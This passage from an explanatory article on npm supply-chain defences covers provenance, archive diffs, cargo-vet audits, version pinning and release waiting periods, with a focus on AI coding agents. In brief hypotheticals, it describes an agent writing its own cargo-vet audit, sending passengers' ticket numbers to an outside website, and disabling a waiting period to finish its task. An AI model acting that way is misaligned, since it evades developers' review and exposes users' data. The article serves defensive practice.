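A similar attack hit TanStack, a family of packages for building web pages, in May 2026. Attackers planted files in a cache that the release build later reused, then took the publishing token from the build machine's memory. They used it to publish 84 malicious archives across 42 TanStack packages, also with valid provenance. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, explains that npm's built-in provenance doesn't require builds to be isolated from one another. Isolation would have blocked the route through the cache, but even an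 isolated build will package malicious code if the source contains it.

Trusted publishing has also had design flaws. npm identified a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID, according to *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026), a contributed article about research by Bloom Security. Bloom found more than 1,500 packages that attackers could have exploited because of this. GitHub released a fix on October 2, 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report.

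Provenance is still worth checking because it makes it difficult for an impostor to pass off a package as another project's work, and a sudden loss of provenance is a useful warning. But provenance doesn't show whether `timegrid` 1.6.3 is safe to run. GitHub has added a separate check for releases that use staged publishing, where a new version waits for a maintainer's approval. The maintainer can approve the version only after a malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

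### Comparing the published archives

To see what changed inside `timegrid`, the reviewer can run `npm diff --diff=timegrid@1.4.0 --diff=timegrid@1.6.3`, which downloads both archives and prints the differences without installing either.

Comparing package sizes would have worked well on Codegen. Sharma reports that version 0.5.3 was 41,621 bytes and the malicious 0.5.4 was 5,658,449 bytes, about 136 times as large. Most of the increase was a single file of scrambled code. npm's lockfile doesn't record sizes, so the dependency diff doesn't show the increase.

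Comparing axios 1.14.0 with 1.14.1 would have shown only the changed manifest. The reviewer would also have had to open `plain-crypto-js` and notice its install script. A review of package contents therefore needs to cover every new or updated package in the lockfile, including transitive ones, which is a lot of reading after a large update.

*Trusting code in the wild* (2024) surveyed Rust developers and found that most were unlikely to review upstream code changes before accepting them. Many skimmed an update for anything unusual, and they looked more carefully when adding a package than when updating one. These habits make a hijacked release of a familiar package easier to miss.

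### Code that is missing from the source repository

The code a reviewer reads on GitHub may differ from the code npm installs. Maintainers upload an archive to the registry separately, and it can contain files that the repository doesn't have. The backdoor found in 2024 in XZ Utils, a compression tool used by most Linux systems, relied on a file that was in the release archives but not in the public repository.

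Imtiaz and Williams measured how common such files were in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022). They took the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries and compared each archive with the commit labeled as that release. They also checked the code they could trace to the repository for signs that a second person had reviewed it, such as a GitHub review or a different person merging the change.

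| Registry | Updates compared | Had a file missing from the repository | Fully reviewed | Not reviewed at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 7,178 | 34.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| PyPI | 6,089 | 34.3% | 24.3% | 30.0% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 5,351 | 6.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% |
| crates.io (Rust) | 6,326 | 1.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
| All | 24,944 | 20.1% | 11.0% | 36.5% |

Most of the missing files seem to have been harmless. In npm, 89.4% were JavaScript files, and many were probably generated from source code in another form, so a missing file alone is a weak warning sign. A file that first appears in a new version is more suspicious, and about half of the packages with missing files had them in only some of their updates.

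The review figures for npm are probably too low, because Imtiaz and Williams couldn't trace generated code to a reviewed change. They also couldn't analyze about a quarter of the updates they selected, usually because the repository had no label for the release. The data is from 2021, and no newer study of similar size seems to have measured how much package code gets reviewed.

Newer studies instead examine why archives and repositories differ. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) lists generated files, edits made by the build process, and rebuilding from the wrong commit among the causes. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) found at least one source file missing from the repository in 23 of 28 Java packages, a small sample. For version 7.3.7 of Vite, a popular tool for building web pages, *Architectural Debt Enforcement under Incomplete Observation* (2026)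 verified the provenance and matched it to the expected source code, but did not reproduce the build, so it did not confirm that this source code produces the published files.

An independent rebuild can fill this gap. If somebody builds `timegrid` 1.6.3 from its public source on a separate machine and gets the same files, an attacker can't have added anything during publication. SLSA recommends this as a complement to provenance. A rebuild would probably have exposed the Codegen releases, whose malicious files weren't in the project's source. But it works only for packages whose builds produce the same files every time, and it can't detect malicious code in the source.

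### Sharing audits with cargo-vet

Few teams can read every update, so it makes sense to share the work. Mozilla built cargo-vet for this purpose in Rust projects. When a project starts using it, the tool lists all existing dependencies as exemptions. After that, the check fails if `Cargo.lock` contains any other version that nobody has audited. An auditor can read a whole package or only the changes since an audited version, then records the result in a file in the repository. Projects can import these files from organizations they trust.

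If `ferry-board` were a Rust project, an update to `timegrid` 1.6.3 would fail this check until the developer, or an organization she trusts, had read the changes since 1.4.0. The delay also helps, because attackers often lose their access, or the registry removes the release, before anyone does the audit.

The result still depends on the auditor, who may miss a well-hidden backdoor. cargo-vet also lets a project trust every release from a named publisher. This saves time, but the project would then accept a release from a hijacked account like Saayman's. Audits are files in the repository, so a coding agent could write one for its own update. A project that uses cargo-vet should require a person to approve changes to those files.

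### Code outside the lockfile

Some third-party code reaches a project without any entry in its lockfile, so neither a frozen install nor dependency diff review can control it.

Install scripts can download code that the lockfile has no hash for. The install script in `plain-crypto-js` downloaded its backdoor this way. Limits on network access help prevent such downloads.

Copied code is harder to track. Veracode found one package that contained the malicious axios inside its own files and another that included the `plain-crypto-js` payload directly. Searching lockfiles for `axios` and `plain-crypto-js` could miss both. A project can also copy code itself, as the Go developer interviewed by Gamage and colleagues recommended for a single file. This avoids a new dependency and puts the code in front of reviewers, but the project no longer gets automatic warnings about flaws found in the original.

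Container images bundle a program with much of an operating system. A project usually picks one by a label such as `node:24`, which the publisher can later attach to a different image. Using the image's hash instead fixes the contents but doesn't show what they are. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) compared the files in container images and other software with the lists that were supposed to describe them, and found that unlisted files were common. Some of these files had known vulnerabilities, and the search also uncovered three serious new ones. Vanderlee and Carrera describe an attack campaign in early 2026 that compromised images on Docker Hub, the main public source of containers, as well as packages on npm and PyPI.

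Build actions have the same problem with labels. In `actions/checkout@v4`, `v4` is a label that the action's owner can move to new code, while a full commit hash always refers to the same code. Larsen and colleagues report that attackers had poisoned GitHub Actions linked to the security tools Trivy and Checkmarx shortly before the axios attack. Agents tend to write these labels from memory, so a reviewer should ask for commit hashes instead.

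An agent can also misuse a package the team has already approved. Suppose `ferry-board` includes a trusted package for web requests, and the agent uses it to send passengers' ticket numbers to an outside website that draws the codes. The manifest and lockfile don't change, so the dependency diff is empty. The harbour developer would find the problem only by reading the agent's code.

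## Fixed versions, updates and waiting periods

Even with frozen installs and diff review, someone still has to decide when to move `ferry-board` to a new version of a package. Staying on `timegrid` 1.4.0 avoids a hijacked 1.6.3 but also misses every security fix released since 1.4.0.

Advice on whether to use exact versions or version ranges has long conflicted. In a 2020 survey cited by He and colleagues, most npm developers preferred ranges, while a 2023 survey they also cite ranked exact versions among the three best-value safeguards against supply chain attacks. Since about 2020, npm projects have been replacing ranges with exact versions.

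### Exact versions in the manifest

He and colleagues tested whether that change helps. They took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm, and copied each manifest without the carets and tildes, so that `^1.4.0` became `1.4.0`. They used npm's `--before` option to resolve both the original and the copy as of five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. The simulation assumed that nobody updated anything by hand, which makes exact versions look worse than they would in a well-maintained project.

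| Average per project | Original manifest | Exact versions |
|---|---|---|
| Version ranges anywhere in the dependency tree | 432.4 | 427.8 |
| Automatic updates since the first date | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Dependencies with a known vulnerability | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Packages present in more than one version | 22.4 | 23.5 |

The first row measures exposure to malicious releases, because a version range lets npm install a new release automatically. Exact versions reduced this exposure by about 1%, while vulnerable dependencies rose by about a quarter. The benefit is small because a project controls only its direct dependencies. The median GitHub project in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones.

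The effect also depends on the size of the dependency tree. In the fitted model, exact versions change the natural logarithm of the number of ranges by −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*), where *n* is the number of packages. The model gives about 17% fewer ranges for a tree of 50 packages, no benefit at 498, and about 12% more ranges at 2,000. About 26% of the GitHub projects had more than 498 packages.

### Why exact versions can add ranges

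The increase comes from how npm shares packages. Suppose `ferry-board` starts using two more packages, `harbourmap` and `chartkit`, and that `chartkit` has four dependencies of its own. `ferry-board` accepts `chartkit` `^2.1.0`, and `harbourmap` requires `^2.3.0`, so one copy of 2.3.0 suits both. If the developer deletes her carets, `ferry-board` requires exactly 2.1.0. npm then installs 2.1.0 for the project and 2.3.0 for `harbourmap`, and each copy has its own list of ranges:

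| Whose ranges | With carets | With exact versions |
|---|---|---|
| `ferry-board`'s, for `harbourmap` and `chartkit` | 2 | 0 |
| `harbourmap`'s, for `chartkit` | 1 | 1 |
| `chartkit`'s, for its four dependencies | 4 | 8, across two copies |
| Total | 7 | 9 |

This count probably overstates the extra risk. The two copies of `chartkit` likely depend on the same four packages, with overlapping version ranges, so a single hijacked release would satisfy both. Having both copies helps an attacker only if the older one allows versions that the newer one excludes, or depends on a package that the newer one has dropped. The finding that exact versions do little to protect a large project is therefore better supported than the finding that they increase its risk.

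Most other package managers must find a single version of each package. He and his colleagues expect exact versions to cause more conflicts there, but not to increase exposure.

### What this implies for a lockfile

*Pinning Is Futile* (He et al.) examines the practice of pinning exact versions in manifests and recommends that applications commit a lockfile instead. A lockfile also fixes the versions of transitive packages, so the manifest's version ranges matter only when somebody updates the lockfile or installs the project as a library.

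Lockfiles have a drawback of their own, which is that every team has to decide separately when to update hundreds of packages it never chose. He and colleagues therefore simulated sharing that work. In their model of 1.57 million npm packages, compromising one of the 1,000 most influential ones would affect 1.93% of all npm downloads on average. They then assumed that the maintainers of a few central packages fixed their dependencies' versions, reviewed every update, and passed on only the safe ones:

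| Packages taking part | Reduction if they fix direct dependencies | Reduction if they fix the whole tree for their users |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 51% |
| 100 | 30% | 76% |

These figures are a best case, since the model assumes that reviewers catch every malicious update and never delay a good one. The last column also requires npm to let a package impose its lockfile on the projects that install it. `npm-shrinkwrap.json` did roughly that until npm 12 removed it.

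### Which version ranges fall behind

Rahman, Marley and colleagues (2025), in *Which Is Better For Reducing Outdated and Vulnerable Dependencies*, used historical records instead of a simulation. They followed about 16,000 dependencies of leading npm, PyPI and Cargo packages, and estimated how quickly each kind of manifest entry led to an outdated or vulnerable version. They counted a version as vulnerable only if a fixed one was available. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare the risk at any given moment with the risk for an exact version:

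| Manifest entry | Example | Risk of becoming outdated | Risk of becoming vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | `1.4.0` | 1 | 1 |
| Patch updates | `~1.4.0` | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| Minor and patch updates | `^1.4.0` | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Upper and lower limits | `>1.4.0 <1.7.0` | 0.62 | 2.69 |
| Any later version | `>=1.4.0` | 0.01 | No cases |

Caret ranges were 43% less likely than exact versions to become vulnerable. The paper's conclusion states the opposite, apparently by mistake, since its abstract and results both show a lower risk for caret ranges.

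The figure for tildes is strange. Rahman and colleagues suggest that maintainers often fix only one major version, and they found 1,553 packages in which a flaw affected several major versions but only one received the fix. A missing fix could make `~1.4.0` as bad as `1.4.0`, but hardly worse, because the tilde accepts the same version and every later 1.4 patch. Unless patch releases often introduce new flaws, projects that use tildes must differ from the others in other ways. Such differences may also partly explain the good result for carets.

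Rahman and colleagues recommend combining version ranges with a regularly updated lockfile, in agreement with He and colleagues. For `ferry-board`, this means keeping `^1.4.0` in the manifest and installing the version recorded in the lockfile.

Many teams don't update regularly. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* uses "stale pin" for a package released with an old exact version of a dependency when a newer one already exists. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* reports that 87% of organizations run at least one service with a known exploitable vulnerability.

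### How a waiting period changes resolution

A waiting period lets a project update often without being among the first to install a release. The package manager ignores any version published less than a set time ago and otherwise resolves dependencies as usual.

Suppose `timegrid` 1.6.3 came out this morning, 1.6.2 is two months old, and `ferry-board`'s `.npmrc` contains `min-release-age=3`. When an agent runs `npm update timegrid`, npm skips 1.6.3 and picks 1.6.2. It applies the same filter to transitive packages such as `zonetable`. If the manifest required `^1.6.3`, no version in that range would be old enough, and npm would stop with an error.

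A one-day wait would have kept out both axios 1.14.1 and the malicious Codegen versions, because npm removed them within about eight hours. In the earlier calculation, the same wait would cut the 12.5% risk from a single lockfile update to zero.

This protection depends on someone finding the malware in time. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together had more than 2 billion weekly downloads. The malicious versions were available for about two hours. GitHub also cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which a waiting period could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases.

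He and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found malicious packages stayed available for much longer, 209 days on average. The two figures probably describe different packages. GitHub's argument concerns popular ones, which many people and scanners watch. A package with few users, like `pixelpack`, could stay compromised for much longer than three days.

GitHub acknowledges that a waiting period does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers, or a compromised build system. As a general rule, this is too pessimistic about compromised build systems. Codegen's attacker used the project's own release process, and a one-day wait would still have worked. Whether a waiting period works depends on how soon somebody notices the malicious release, however the attacker published it.

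### Settings and defaults

These are the settings in late 2026:

| Tool | Setting | Default | How to make an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | `min-release-age`, in days | Off | `min-release-age-exclude` |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge`, in minutes | 1,440 (one day) since version 11 | `minimumReleaseAgeExclude` |
| uv | `exclude-newer`, a date or a period such as `7 days` | Off unless the user sets it | `exclude-newer-package` |
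| Dependabot | `cooldown`, in days | Three days | `exclude`; security updates are exempt |

Most of these settings are recent. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), pnpm and Yarn added theirs in September 2025, the JavaScript runtime Bun in October, and npm in February 2026. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced the three-day default in July. It applies only to pull requests that Dependabot opens, so it doesn't restrict an agent that runs `npm install`. GitHub also owns npm, which an agent is more likely to use, but leaves the wait off there by default.

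npm's waiting period is set in days and pnpm's in minutes, so a developer who copies a 7 from npm's settings into pnpm's gets a wait of only seven minutes.

pnpm's default is also weaker than it looks. *npm pnpm 11.1.3*, a copy of release notes from May 2026, describes a "loose" mode that applies while a project keeps the built-in one-day value. If resolution still ends on a version that is too new, for instance because the manifest names it exactly, pnpm adds that version to the exclusion list and installs it. The only signs are an information message and a new line in `pnpm-workspace.yaml`, which is neither the manifest nor the lockfile. A project that wants pnpm to enforce the wait should turn on `minimumReleaseAgeStrict`, and reviewers should read changes to that file.

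Tools with different waiting periods can also conflict. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes frozen installs that failed on Dependabot's pull requests because pnpm rejected a version of `caniuse-lite` that was less than a day old. This transitive dependency has a new release almost every day. A bot or agent that writes the lockfile should wait at least as long as the build server requires. The failures show that pnpm can enforce its rule during a frozen install, so it would also block an agent's pull request that contains a very new version.

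### Exceptions for urgent fixes

A filter based only on age delays a security fix as long as any other new release. Shigeoka (2025), in *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates*, describes a project whose one-day wait blocked an urgent fix for a major library. The developers bypassed the wait by adding the package to the exclusion list.

npm handles this case openly. According to npm's documentation, if the wait prevents `npm audit fix` from installing a patched version, npm keeps the vulnerable one, prints a warning, and exits with an error code. Somebody then has to add an exception or shorten the wait.

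npm's exceptions work by package name. If the developer exempts `timegrid` to get a fix in 1.6.3, npm will also accept 1.6.4 an hour after its release, so she should remove the exception once she has the fix. `timegrid`'s own dependencies still have to wait unless she exempts them as well.

Dependabot makes the exception automatically and opens security updates immediately. The package manager may not make the same exception, so a project that uses both can get a prompt pull request with a fix that pnpm or npm then won't install.

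### Who had adopted waiting periods

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot. By April 2026, 135 of them (9.2%) had turned on the cooldown option, which appeared in July 2025.

Of the 92 projects that gave a reason, 83 mentioned security. In 43 cases, the change was prompted by a warning from a program such as zizmor, which checks build settings for security problems, so some maintainers may have been clearing a warning instead of weighing the risks. The largest monthly increases came in March and April 2026, around the time of the axios attack, but the study can't show that the attack caused them.

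The most common wait was seven days, used in 64% of the settings that gave a general delay, and waits ranged from 2 to 42 days. Few projects used separate waits for major, minor and patch updates, and some that started with them later switched to a single wait. Only five projects excluded any packages from the wait. Their reasons included trust in their own organization's packages and the need for quick fixes to cryptographic ones. One project had no waiting period because it wrote `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`.

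No project gave up the feature entirely. The few that removed it for some packages did so because of technical problems, and most restored it later. Tanaka and colleagues stress that the popularity of a seven-day waiting period doesn't make it the best choice. The adoption rate is out of date, because every project that uses Dependabot's version updates on GitHub now gets a three-day waiting period unless it opts out.

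### Does waiting only postpone detection?

A commenter in the forum discussion *Pnpm has a new setting to stave off supply chain attacks* objected that if everyone waits three days, detecting an attack will take more than three days. Another replied that plenty of npm users would still install new releases immediately, and that automated scanners do much of the detection.

The reply holds up fairly well. Scanners can examine a package as soon as it reaches the registry, without waiting for anyone to install it. Maintainers can notice releases they didn't publish. Outsiders noticed the axios attack within about 40 minutes. And since npm's waiting period is off by default, people won't stop installing new releases early any time soon.

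Some attacks are discovered only because the malware disrupts a victim's machine, as happened with LiteLLM. If everyone waited equally long before installing new releases, these discoveries would come later and waiting would offer less protection. Varying the waits reduces the problem, because a project that waits seven days can learn from attacks on projects that wait one. This is somewhat unfair to the early installers, who take the risk for everyone else. Registries could rely less on early victims by scanning releases before publishing them, as GitHub does for staged releases.

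### Does faster exploitation make waiting too costly?

Sharma and colleagues point out that waiting periods keep projects on outdated code for longer. They also cite an August 2026 article by David Wheeler arguing that the volume of new vulnerabilities makes faster updates necessary. When a fix comes out, attackers can compare it with the previous version to find the flaw, so a three-day wait may give them enough time to start exploiting it.

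Exempting security updates from the wait addresses most of this objection, provided that the exemption applies without a person having to notice the problem. But when a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, there is no advisory to trigger the exemption, so the project keeps the flawed version until the waiting period ends.

When a waiting period delays a fix, the harm depends on how quickly the project would otherwise have updated. A team that updates once a month receives a new release 15 days late on average, and a three-day wait makes that about 18. The median dependency in Datadog's data is 278 days behind its latest major version. For teams like these, updating more often would help far more than removing the wait. The delay matters most for projects whose bots or agents would have installed the fix on the same day, but those projects are also the most exposed to a hijacked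 release.

### Newest release or delayed release

Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, makes agents declare the latest release, but a waiting period blocks that release for a day or more. If `timegrid` 1.6.3 came out this morning and an agent writes the exact version 1.6.2, YUL rejects it and recommends 1.6.3. If npm has a three-day wait, it then won't install 1.6.3. An agent that gets both messages may try to turn off the wait to finish its task. In its default mode, pnpm would add 1.6.3 to the exclusion list and install it, so the agent wouldn't need to turn off the wait.

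The conflict mostly disappears when the agent writes a version range. YUL accepts `^1.6.2` because the range allows the latest release, and npm resolves it to 1.6.2 until 1.6.3 is old enough. YUL also accepts `npm install timegrid` without a version, in which case npm selects one using its filter. The conflict is harder to avoid with GitHub Actions, because YUL recommends the exact commit of the newest release.

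YUL addresses old versions that a model remembers from its training data, whose flaws may be public and already fixed in later releases, while the waiting period addresses releases so new that nobody has had time to examine them. Sharma and colleagues don't consider the danger of new releases. During the three hours that axios 1.14.1 was available, a rule requiring the newest release could have directed agents to the malware.

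Both threats can be covered because they concern versions of very different ages. The versions that models recalled in Wang and colleagues' tests were typically many months old, so allowing an agent to be three days behind gives up very little. A combined rule could work like this:

1. List the published versions that suit the project, leaving out those with a malware report or a known vulnerability.
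2. Leave out versions less than three days old, unless a public advisory names that exact version as the fix for a flaw in the one the project uses.
3. Choose the newest version that remains, and record it in the lockfile.
4. If the choice relied on the exception in step 2, ask a person to look at the package's changes before anything installs it.

The exception should depend on an advisory from a database that the project trusts, not on release notes, because an attacker can describe any release as an urgent fix. It should also cover one version instead of the whole package. The table compares the three rules for `timegrid`:

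| Situation | Newest release | Three-day wait | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent remembers 1.4.0 from last year | Replaces it with the newest | Allows it | Replaces it with the newest that is old enough |
| An attacker published 1.6.3 this morning | Requires 1.6.3 | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| 1.6.3 fixes a publicly known flaw | Requires 1.6.3 | Refuses it unless somebody adds an exception | Allows it after a person has looked |
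| 1.6.3 fixes a flaw that nobody has announced | Requires 1.6.3 | Refuses it | Refuses it for three days |

The last row shows the downside of the combined rule. Dependabot already follows a similar rule for scheduled updates, waiting three days after ordinary releases but not delaying security fixes. YUL could apply the same rule to agents by comparing against the newest release that is at least three days old.
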